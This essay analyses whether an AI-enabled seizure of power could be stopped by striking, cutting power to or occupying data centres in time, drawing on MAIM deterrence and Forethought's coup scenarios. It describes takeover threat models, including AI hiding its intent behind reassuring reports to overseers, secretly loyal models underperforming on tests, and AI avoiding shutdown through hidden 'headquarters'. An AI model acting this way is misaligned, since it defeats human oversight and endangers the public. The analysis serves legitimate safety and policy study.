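# Whether an AI-enabled seizure of power would be decided before its compute could be struck

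## The question, the two intervals and the ways compute can be stopped

An AI-enabled seizure of power is an illegitimate takeover of a state by one person or a small group relying mainly on AI rather than on many human supporters. Nobody has carried one out. Ordinary coup plotters need soldiers, police and officials to obey them. A group with sufficiently capable AI could manage with far fewer people, since AI systems would do much of the planning, hacking, administration and perhaps fighting. But the group would depend on compute, meaning the chips and the data centres and power supply that run them. Data centres are large and immobile. In March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles forced three of Amazon's offline, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

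Some people think this dependence makes the group easy to stop. If the attempt depends on a few buildings with known addresses, anyone with an air force or control of the power lines can end it. Others think force would arrive too late, because the outcome might be irreversible within days, or that the forces able to strike would by then take orders from the group.

The disagreement is at least a decade old. The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed a version of it in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources, but he made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities. Most of the argument since has been about that exception, and therefore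 about timing.

### Two phases and one condition

In the preparation phase, the group builds the means to seize power while hiding its purpose. The open phase runs from the first unmistakable hostile act until the outcome is settled. This division follows Bostrom, although the schemer in his scenario is an AI system rather than a group of people. *Superintelligence 8*, a later post from the same reading group, summarises his two stages as "covert preparation", in which the system makes its plans and pretends to be nice, and "overt implementation", in which it carries them out.

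The group wants a decisive advantage, a lead so large that opponents can no longer prevent it from getting its way. Bostrom's definition is more demanding, which a commenter under KatjaGrace's post gives as a level of advantage "sufficient for complete world domination". A group that wants to control only one country needs less. A lead that would disappear if the power were cut is not decisive while somebody can still cut it. So a group that runs on compute is not safe until it either no longer needs the compute or has made sure that nobody willing to stop the compute is able to.

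Two intervals then matter. The window of vulnerability is the time between the first sign an outsider could recognise and the point after which stopping the compute no longer changes the outcome. Response time is the time opponents need to notice, identify who is responsible, decide, act and have the action take effect. A strike, meaning a physical attack that disables compute or its power supply, matters only if

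> noticing + identifying + deciding + acting + taking effect < window of vulnerability.

Both intervals start at the first recognisable sign, so any delay in noticing it counts against the defenders. Acting quickly enough is necessary but far from sufficient, because a government can still fail by hitting the wrong building or because its pilots refuse to fly.

Flight time is only part of response time. It belongs to the fourth item on the list, and the second and third may well take longer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council facing a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. They also wanted a plan for finding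 compromised systems and shutting them down, and indicated that the United States had not done the thinking needed to produce one.

In the exercise, the attacker was identified about one game week after the attack. The designers scripted that delay, so it doesn't measure how long attribution takes, and they made the culprit an uncontrolled AI rather than a human group. Still, if a week is even roughly realistic, identifying the attacker would by itself take longer than an open phase of three days.

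The five items can overlap. A government can move forces into position before it knows whom to blame, and a plan agreed in advance can cut the time needed to decide from days to minutes. But a government that blames the wrong party has to start identifying the group again with less time left. Whatever action the government takes can also be slow to take effect, because a site may have backup generators and the group may have copies of its AI system running elsewhere.

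### When the clock starts

A short open phase is, by itself, little reason to think a strike would come too late, because the window for a strike also includes any recognisable preparation beforehand. Suppose the open phase lasts three days and a government needs two weeks to respond. If six months of recognisable preparation came first, the window is about six months long and the government has time to spare. If the preparation was completely hidden, the window is three days at most and the government would respond too late.

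A group might also finish preparing in secret, and no longer need the data centres, before it does anything hostile. There would then be no window, however slowly the open phase unfolded.

The answer therefore depends heavily on what counts as a sign an outsider could recognise. A shot fired at a parliament counts, but earlier signs are harder to interpret. A company that buys more chips, builds robots and restricts its best model to a handful of executives might be preparing a takeover, or it might be expanding its business and protecting its secrets. Raising an armed force is slow and visible today, as the research organisation Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out, but AI could make it fast and secret.

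When a sign is ambiguous, the start of the window can be dated in two ways. One can say that the window opened when the sign appeared, and that noticing then took months because nobody could tell what it meant. Or one can say that the window opened only when the evidence became clear. The window and the response time are both longer under the first description, but the answer to whether the strike came in time is the same. It is a mistake to count the window from the first odd purchase order and the response time from the first shot, because that adds months of slack that no government would actually have.

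### Training a model and running it

AI needs compute both to train models and to run them. In training, developers use a very large number of chips to adjust the model's weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes weights as the billions of numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. A model must be run to do any work, from answering a question to directing ten thousand agents in a hacking campaign. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the most advanced models are trained and run in big data centres that need a lot of power and cooling.

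The two uses of compute matter at different times in a crisis. Stopping a training run during the preparation phase can deny the group a capability it doesn't have yet. This matters most if the group is counting on an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress accelerates rapidly. Once the open phase begins, the group presumably has the model it needs, so stopping further training over the next three days achieves almost nothing. Stopping the running copies would hurt the group at that point, because those copies do its work.

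Running copies are also harder to tie to particular sites. Developers already serve their models from several data centres, and a group that has copied its weights elsewhere can start again wherever it finds enough chips, but at a smaller scale. A rented server room might be enough for a group that needs fifty copies at once, but not for one that needs a million. Any weapons that carry their own chips would keep working after the data centre stopped. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* cautions that if capable AI comes to need fewer resources in the longer run, its dependence on physical sites will fall towards that of older digital technologies. That would weaken the case for striking compute.

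### Four ways to stop compute

A government can bomb a data center, have its electricity cut, order the operator to shut down, or send people to take over the site. The times below are rough and are measured from when someone gives the order.

| Method | Speed after the order | Reversibility | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Minutes to hours with forces in position, otherwise days | Poor: someone has to repair or rebuild | Whoever commands suitable forces, including a foreign government |
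| Power cut | Minutes, unless the site has its own generation | Good | A grid operator or utility, within its legal powers |
| Legal shutdown order | Hours, if the company obeys | Very good | A government body or court with authority over the company |
| Occupation of the site | Hours to days | Good: the machines stay intact | Whoever commands police or troops in the country |

A recent example of a legal order came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours, according to Rozenshtein, it withdrew both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it disagreed with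 the order but was complying, and that its other models stayed available. About two weeks later the government relaxed the controls and Fable 5 came back worldwide, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

That is impressively fast, but it would be a mistake to read too much into it. The hours cover only acting and taking effect. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the administration had already asked the company to fix a security flaw or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. The letter also stopped access to two models, not the machines they ran on. Its legal basis was most likely export control, which concerns foreigners, so a similar letter might not bind American executives using their own model in their own building. Most importantly, the letter worked because the company obeyed it.

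Cutting the power needs less cooperation from the people inside a data centre. According to Utility Dive, a 2025 Texas law requires data centres and other large non-critical users on the state's main grid to accept cuts when the grid operator has to shed load in an emergency. The operator can disconnect them remotely, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. In July 2026 the state's utility commission went further, ruling that the cut imposed on a data centre paired with its own generator may exceed that generator's capacity, according to the law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). But these legal powers are for a grid under stress, so they would not cover a coup that took place when there was plenty of spare electricity.

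On-site generators also make it harder to stop compute by cutting grid power. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*, covers an analysis which found that 30% of planned data-centre capacity is due to use power that developers generate themselves, mostly from gas. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a site in Virginia that has run its own plant since September 2025 and takes all its electricity from it. The site has no grid connection, so cutting grid power would not shut it down.

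Occupation works even if a data centre has generators, since whoever holds the building can switch the machines off by hand. American law offers at least a partial basis for it. The Defense Production Act, as Lawfare quotes it, lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, a power the government used in the Korean War to ration metals such as aluminium and copper. But allocating a data centre's capacity on paper falls short of putting soldiers in the server hall, and the soldiers would have to get past whoever is guarding it. Unlike the other methods, occupation also leaves the occupier with working compute, which is a benefit if the occupier is honest but a disaster if the occupier is the person planning the coup.

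A foreign government can't issue a binding order to shut down a site or have the local utility cut its power, and it can't occupy the site without invading. Its remaining options are to strike the site or use less visible means. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition over AI, lists such means alongside strikes, including cyberattacks and interference with supply chains.

The method that is quickest to carry out may not give the shortest response time, because a leader will take time to be very sure before bombing a building full of engineers. The government can send a letter on thin evidence because it can withdraw the letter two weeks later. In June, access ended while Anthropic and the government were still disputing the basic facts. A letter works fairly well in the preparation phase, when a group that is still hiding its purpose has a reason to obey a lawful order and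 outsiders can recognise a refusal as a sign of that purpose. In the open phase, the group can ignore the letter, which leaves only the methods that need force.

Who has that force depends on who is seizing power. An executive coup is a seizure of power by someone who already heads the government. The plotter starts out in command of the forces that could strike, so the main doubt is whether anyone would use them against the plotter. In a company-led coup, the leaders of an AI developer seize power, starting without command of any armed force. The government has the forces that could strike at the outset, and the main doubt is whether it would use them in time.

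## Arguments that the outcome could be settled within days

The argument goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom thought an AI system might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days, which he called a "fast takeoff". The system would act covertly while people could still switch it off, and openly only once it was strong enough not to need secrecy. In this scenario, the open phase is short because the system chooses when to begin it and has no reason to do so before it expects to win quickly.

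*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, lists the abilities Bostrom attributed to such a system. It could avoid attempting any takeover that people might detect and stop, and it could design weapons that are quick and cheap to build yet able to overpower a military. Anyone who grants both abilities has more or less assumed that a strike would come too late. Later writers have tried to reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions.

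### Control of the computers comes first

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) that developers would lose control early and that people might not notice. If AI systems are piloting robots that shoot people, they have already done many things their developers would have penalised in training, so the developers must have lost control earlier. Everything developers use to keep control is software on computers, including the program that adjusts the weights and the tools for inspecting what a model is doing. An AI that took over those computers could send its overseers reassuring reports while it prepared, and visible violence would come last.

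Shulman argues that an AI would have reason to stay hidden and let humans go on building giant server farms, because there are only so many of them and people know where they are. People could still destroy the servers until the AI controlled society or had infrastructure that worked without humans. An AI that could kill most of a country's population might also deter that country from trying. If the AI waited long enough, the open phase of its takeover would consist of little more than a largely automated military disobeying an order.

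Karnofsky considers the objection that people could unplug the servers, and thinks this would hinder hostile AIs without stopping them. If their intentions became obvious, humans could attack the few places where most of the servers are, so the AIs would want what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories undisturbed. Human allies might rent it for them, or they might use a company's servers while faking the work the company thinks they are doing. A headquarters with enough weapons would become awkward to attack, as many small countries are today.

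Karnofsky assumes that a human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing used in training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. But that would take the whole training cluster, which is what an attacker would aim at. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough for ten copies at best. A hidden site with a million copies would then need 100,000 chips and well over 100 megawatts of power, which is hard to pass off as an ordinary rented building. A few thousand copies would need only a few hundred chips. Karnofsky's claim that a modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs therefore depends on much better chips or much more efficient models.

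### From a rogue AI to a human group

Bostrom, Shulman and Karnofsky all write about AI acting on its own behalf, and only some of their reasoning applies to people who use AI to seize power.

The leaders of an AI company already run its computers, so they don't have to break into them. They can also own land, sign leases and buy equipment. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, told 80,000 Hours that AI systems could more easily end up in control of weapons with a human's help, since humans have formal permission to set up organisations and procure military equipment. Shulman's point that control is lost early and invisibly therefore applies fairly well here too, though the people losing it are the company's staff, its auditors and the government.

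Other parts of the argument apply poorly to a human group. Shulman suggests that an AI may not care whether any particular copy of it survives, so the threat of mutual destruction may not deter it. A chief executive probably does care about dying, and can be arrested at home while the data centre is still running. A human group also can't count on the world's other AI systems to join in, as Karnofsky's AIs might. Davidson thinks a rival developer's AI would be more likely to refuse and to help stop the attempt. Defenders would therefore be better off than in the original argument, and would probably have some AI they could trust.

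### A lead that outsiders can't see

Forethought's argument starts from "exclusive access," its term for a few people having much stronger AI than everyone else. Rising costs could leave only one or two developers at the frontier, and whichever automated AI research first could pull away from the other. The company's managers would restrict the strongest hacking and weapons-design abilities on safety grounds, but a chief executive could demand unmonitored access to them. Davidson imagined a leader secretly diverting 1% of the company's compute to plotting. Because the company could run hundreds of millions of copies of its AI, this would be like having a million capable people plotting full-time.

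These leaders might also be able to hide how capable their systems were. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, no rule required developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. Hundreds of people worked on each new model and might have revealed its capabilities, but a company whose AI does the research no longer needs them. A model that was secretly loyal to the leaders could also do badly on purpose when outsiders tested it.

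Concealment shortens the window of vulnerability, because an outsider who doesn't know about the lead has little reason to see a new factory or an odd intrusion as a threat. But a company would struggle to hide an extraordinary capability for long while making extraordinary amounts of money from it.

### Four routes to an army

Forethought describes four ways a group could get military force without soldiers. Three start from an army that the state has already automated, and the fourth is a rapid, secret military build-out. Forethought doesn't say how long the open phase of a seizure would last, so the durations here are rough inferences from its scenarios.

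| Route | What must exist beforehand | What an outsider could see | Length of the open phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Autonomous weapons in wide use that obey one person | The weapons, and probably a public row about whom they obey | Hours to days, or a slow slide with no clear start |
| Secret loyalties | Autonomous weapons in wide use with a hidden allegiance | The weapons, but not the allegiance unless an audit finds it | Hours to days |
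| Hacking | Autonomous weapons in wide use, a large lead in hacking, and flaws common to many systems | Perhaps a failed or partial intrusion | Hours to days, longer if defenders win back some systems |
| Rapid, secret build-out | Automated factories, robots, materials and energy | Construction, purchases and power use, all with an innocent explanation | Days if the weapons are ready, months if production still has to switch |

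A flawed command structure for military robots would mainly help a head of state. Weapons today do what their operators tell them, and the operators answer for any crime. A government in a hurry might build robots that also do what they are told, but have no operators to hold responsible. Davidson expects people to see the danger and object, but he thinks they could lose the argument to a powerful leader in the middle of an arms race. In episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI risk, he doubted that such a leader would show more force than necessary. He expected the leader to ignore one check after another until it became clear that nobody could do anything about it. There may then be no unmistakable first hostile act, and so no obvious moment to order a strike.

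Secret loyalties are more useful to the head of an AI company. The executive would have AI researchers train the next models to be secretly loyal to him or her, and those models would pass the loyalty on until some of their successors were designing weapons. This could take years, and the evidence could be found at any point. Davidson notes that someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of an old model. He also wonders whether a company could plant a loyalty across a whole military, where hundreds of AI systems would control hundreds of kinds of equipment and contractors would check the designs. The company might find it very hard to know in advance whether the plan would work.

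In Forethought's hacking scenario, a president has kept the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small circle. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks his own army's AI systems, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

During the open phase, a quick strike on compute would help most against a takeover by hacking. The attackers may have to keep fighting the army's engineers for control of the hacked weapons, and the AI doing that work probably runs in a data centre. A strike would do little against an army built to be disloyal, because its weapons would already obey the plotter and could run on their own chips.

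### Winning without defeating the army

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a coup might need as few as 10,000 drones. He takes from the political scientist Naunihal Singh the view that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side, so plotters win by convincing everybody that they have already won. A tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest did nothing, so the drones would not need to beat tanks. Forethought describes a version for a military in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack the adviser and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support.

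A coup can win because everyone thinks it has won. This is probably the best reason to think the open phase could be short, since people can change their minds in an afternoon about who is in charge. But such a coup can fail later if people stop thinking it has won. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana, where soldiers took power and later handed it back because discontent was so widespread. A government like that needs people to go to work, but he says that with sufficiently powerful AI, the new rulers could replace those who refused.

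A group that used AI to run the ministries and replace a striking workforce would need a great deal of compute, and it would depend on its data centres more in the weeks after the coup than on the day itself. Disabling them in those weeks could still change the outcome if someone able to do it was still willing, which depends on who commands the armed forces by then.

### From factories to drones

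The build-out is the only route that gives a company an army when there is no automated state military to subvert. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates AI development and then most other work, replaces all its own employees and invents years' worth of technology in months. It raises trillions of dollars and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. The government, worried about monopoly power, tries to break up the company. The chief executive then orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials and patrol the capital while the executive takes over as acting head of state.

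Most of this would happen in full view, because trillions of dollars, new factories and a robot workforce are hard to hide. The government in the story notices them but thinks it is dealing with a monopoly. Only the switch to weapons is hidden, and Davidson thinks a company with a large industrial base could make that switch "within a few months". That is a long time for a government that can get a model withdrawn within hours, as Washington did in June 2026, but only if the government knows the switch has begun. With inspectors in the factories, it might know within days. If no humans work there and no outsiders have a right to inspect, it might not find out until the drones are used.

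A company could avoid some of this exposure by making weapons from the start, in a few factories that officially produce industrial robots. Building ten thousand small drones doesn't require a large industrial base, and Ukraine hid attack drones inside Russia before its June 2025 operation.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks people would notice a hostile AI building weapons, even if it had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. In a comment under one of his own articles in Understanding AI, he argued that a large factory needs a permit, and that the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers will figure out what they are building, and some will report it. A deserted island would first need a port and an airport, which might take years to build, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small clandestine workshops could make many small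 arms but not the heavy equipment for a global war.

Lee was replying to Karnofsky, so he had a rogue AI in mind. Several of the obstacles he raised are smaller if a company does the building. A company has a chief executive who can meet the authorities, and it may already hold the permits. If robots do the work, there are no workers to report it, although other firms still have to supply the parts. A coup in one country also requires less equipment than a global war.

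Time is the most convincing obstacle to the build-out. Until the company has automated much of the wider economy, it will get minerals, machine tools and power lines no faster than anyone else. Once it has automated that much, it will be among the most closely watched companies in the world. But Lee's objection applies only to the build-out. On the other three routes, the state has already paid for the weapons, obtained the permits and built the factories.

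### Getting it right the first time

A group that hacks an existing army doesn't need factories to build its own, but its success is less certain. It usually has to find flaws and break in before the coup, then stay unnoticed while the defenders update their software and look for intruders. An update can shut the group out even if the defenders never knew it was there. Forethought argues that one developer's AI may have designed most of the army's systems in a rush and reused the same software, so a few flaws would open nearly all of them. If so, the attack could succeed almost everywhere, but a single repair could also leave the attackers locked out of most of the army when the coup begins.

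Planning has a similar weakness. Davidson told AXRP that he expects strategic planning to come later than skill in coding and mathematics, where AI systems can get good automatic feedback on their attempts. A group could run thousands of simulated coups, but it couldn't test one on the actual president, generals and broadcasters, so it wouldn't find out what the simulations got wrong until the open phase.

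A plan with six independent steps that must all work, each with a 90% chance, succeeds about 53% of the time. More capable AI could improve those odds and prepare fallbacks, and plotters may go ahead without good odds. Davidson counts about 400 coup attempts in the second half of the twentieth century, of which only a little over half succeeded. So uncertainty might not prevent an attempt, but it makes one more likely to stall, with some systems obeying the group and others not. A stall would give a slow government the days it needs to strike the compute.

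### "They'd be shut down"

A blunter objection came up in June 2024 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, when its host, Dwarkesh Patel, interviewed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Patel suggested that the head of Microsoft could already have his engineers find unknown flaws in Windows and get into the president's computer. "They'd be shut down," Aschenbrenner said. He argued that the government wouldn't let them do it and that they couldn't pull off a coup, and Patel agreed.

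Aschenbrenner meant the big technology companies of 2024. Eleven minutes earlier he had called it "quite plausible" that an AI company with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. He expected the government to prevent this by getting closely involved before the danger point, with intelligence agencies running security at the AI companies. He also expected the government to act late and chaotically, as it had with COVID, and only once it was clear what was happening.

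So his confidence depends on the government already being inside the company, or at least watching it closely. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, found no sign of the national project he had predicted, though some of his deadlines run to 2027 or beyond. Control Plane's *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026) agrees with him and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that March. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred it from government use.

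The dispute shows that the US government will punish an AI company that openly refuses its demands. A company planning a coup would presumably give the Pentagon whatever it asked for. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, thought such a company would probably be a military contractor and seem completely loyal. The government could shut the company down once it suspected a plot, but its greater strength would not help it suspect one sooner.

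Patel worried instead that a government project would have the same capabilities and could stage the coup itself. It is then unclear who would shut it down, unless a foreign state did, as in the proposal called MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction).

### Claude Mythos and the size of the group

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for public release. It had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a May 2026 post, argues that models like this shrink the "minimum viable coalition", the smallest group that could cause serious disruption at a chosen moment.

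In the post's scenario, a small group gets early access to a model like Mythos, looks for weaknesses in politically important infrastructure, and times the disruption for an election dispute or a succession crisis. Institutions can no longer coordinate, and the public loses trust in them. The group then uses its political, bureaucratic or security contacts to claim authority. According to the post, Mythos makes the hacking and the timing more plausible. But the group still needs officials who will recognise its claim and officers who won't interfere, and finding software flaws doesn't secure either. One commenter, a self-described hacker, wrote that motivated people in their twenties can already break into uncomfortably important things with ordinary tools, and that the exploit rarely decides the outcome.

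The effect on timing is mostly in the preparation phase. A smaller group has fewer members who might talk. The post also quotes security analysts who think Mythos can turn an unknown flaw into a working attack in under an hour. If that holds for military systems, a group could develop its attacks just before the seizure, leaving less time for defenders' updates to disable them. Both the smaller group and the later development would give outsiders fewer signs to detect.

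Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase access to Mythos so they could repair their systems first. If they do this well, groups that get similar models later will find less to exploit. Until then, a private company is deciding who gets to defend themselves, and according to the post, plotters would have a reason to pressure or infiltrate it. The comments on the post identify the most likely early targets as weak states that rely on a few pieces of digital infrastructure, have poor control of their armed forces and lack a relationship with any AI developer. Such a state could do very little about the compute, which would probably be in another country.

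## Arguments that a strike, or the threat of one, would come first

In most of the scenarios so far, defenders react to a takeover that has begun or is close. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would act much earlier, sabotaging a rival's AI project before it gave anyone a decisive advantage. The March 2025 paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. If the paper is right, a group planning a takeover might lose its data centres while still preparing, because a foreign government that knew nothing about the group feared how capable the AI was becoming.

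### Sabotage before the lead is complete

The three called their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. The resemblance is loose, because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of disabling an AI project before its owner can dominate everyone else. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

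A state would escalate in stages, starting with espionage to learn what its rival was building, then covert sabotage to slow or spoil the training of a model. Open cyberattacks would come next, and then physical attacks on the data centres. Ideally the threat alone would be enough, because a government that expected to lose its project might decide not to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field.

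A threat to strike data centres is credible only if they stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja say the largest ones are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily. The Modern War Institute at West Point lists projects of eleven gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana, while a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so even if the Texas site were buried, it would need cooling equipment at the surface to release eleven gigawatts of heat, and an attacker could hit that equipment. A developer could protect its sites better with enough time and money, but it would fall behind competitors that spent theirs on research.

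Rivals would act early because they might not get another chance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the decisive lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. The first country to achieve this might soon have weapons no other country could match, and perhaps even a defence against nuclear missiles. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. Even allies would worry, because the developer might lose control of the system.

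### What Delaney's 25% measures

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the AI policy institute IAPS, breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability conditional on the ones before it. For simplicity, it assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
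2. China will then attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that the whole dynamic slows AI development by at least six months.

The 25% figure covers cyberattacks and paying criminals to cut cables, as well as bombing data centres. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to use the more violent methods on his list, which runs up to nuclear detonations, so the chance of a physical strike must be well below 25%.

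In another way, the figure is too low for the question of timing. Delaney's second claim already requires the attacks to cause six months of delay, so the first two claims give a 42% chance of that. The third adds that Washington gives in. The 42% is the main figure for judging whether sabotage would come before a takeover, since an attack can delay a project even if its owner refuses to back down. But six months of delay prevents a takeover only if somebody uses the time to discover the plot or build defences.

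All these numbers depend on Delaney's expectation that AI will take months to years to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If progress were much slower, the United States might never get far enough ahead to threaten China, and if it were much faster, China might not notice in time. He thinks the pace he expects would probably give China long enough to notice and respond, and that a sudden jump would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

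If the process took days, the first two claims would both be less likely, because China would have little time to realize it was about to lose its power and little time to attack. Delaney gives no figures for this case. If each of those two claims fell to 30%, a figure used only for illustration, the product would be about 5%.

A coup can be fast even if the AI progress behind it is slow. A foreign government that responded to the growing capability could have months to act, even if the coup took only three days. MAIM can therefore work against a very fast coup, provided that the capability behind it develops slowly and rivals can see it developing.

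### Whether rivals would see it

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals would detect a dangerous advance in time to strike. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that spies can count chips and data centres but can't photograph a better algorithm, which may matter more. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with much less money and infrastructure than American developers were using.

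The example is good evidence that intelligence agencies can miss an important advance, but weaker evidence that they would miss a decisive one, because R1 brought DeepSeek closer to the American developers, not far ahead of them. A company on the verge of superintelligence would probably have more compute than DeepSeek did, and more people watching it.

Arnold also worries that there is a lot to watch, since at least a dozen American companies are developing advanced models, some at several sites. Arnold adds that spying can provoke a crisis, especially since a spy monitoring a project looks just like one stealing it. If progress took Bostrom's "minutes, hours, or days", Arnold doubts that espionage and sabotage could keep up.

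Poor visibility can also lead a state to attack early, on thin evidence, because it fears missing the crucial moment. Its rival knows this and may attack first to avoid becoming the victim. Arnold rightly considers this spiral deeply unstable. But it means that a nervous government could destroy a group's compute in time by luck, after mistaking a cloud-computing project for an attempt to seize power.

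Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but it doesn't make a strike more likely to come in time, because a government that can't see the threat will still be late.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer, which is that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so some of the work of responding is under way before any crisis. States could also agree to verify where chips are and to inspect data centres with the help of AI. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that an intelligence recursion could be over in days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that inspections would let states set an earlier limit if intervening at the recursion proved too late. But most of this inspection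 system doesn't exist, and Arnold notes that the tools might arrive only after AI has passed the point where they were needed.

### Red lines and the fear of war

Even with good intelligence, a government has to decide when a project has gone too far. Delaney observes that AI development has no equivalent of a nuclear launch. A country could add compute a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment to intervene.

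Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating sabotage as justified once a huge fleet of AIs is designing the next generation of AI entirely on its own. They add that a threshold can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

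The comparison with the power grid is less reassuring than it sounds. Everyone notices a blackout, but nobody outside an AI company notices when the last human researcher stops checking the AI's work, and the building's electricity use stays about the same.

Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that early, limited sabotage could serve as a warning to a rival that it had crossed a line. Delaney similarly argues that China would start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. This seems sensible if there are months to spare, because after each step the rival needs time to notice the damage, work out what it means and change course. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a week, a government would have to skip most of these steps and go straight to bombing, with no earlier warnings to point to and little chance to check its evidence.

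Most leaders would be very reluctant to strike a rival's AI infrastructure. Nuclear-armed rivals have avoided major direct wars, and Delaney thinks China might reasonably expect fierce retaliation for a strike on American soil. An attack on AI infrastructure could also look like an attack on the economy or the armed forces, since both depend on it. He adds that strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. Those norms may have weakened since March 2026, when Iran carried out what The Intercept (2026) calls the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. But Iran was already at war, and it was not attacking a nuclear power's own territory.

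Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the AI race. They argue that if one country is trying to dominate all the others, the others will consider desperate measures whether or not anyone has written a theory of deterrence. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the stakes, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The RAND paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* gives some support to the idea that beliefs about the stakes matter more than habit. It finds preventive attack most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders who expect rapid change have the most reason to attack, but they will have less time to do it if they are right.

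*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to slow anyone down. This avoids the problem of when to attack. But a government that relied on this strategy alone would be counting on surviving a rival's lead, and might have no plan ready if it later needed to stop some compute quickly.

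### The evidence a government would want

In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made the case for preparing such plans. It reverses Delaney's roles and considers what the United States should do if China is about to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. Among other things, it recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene.

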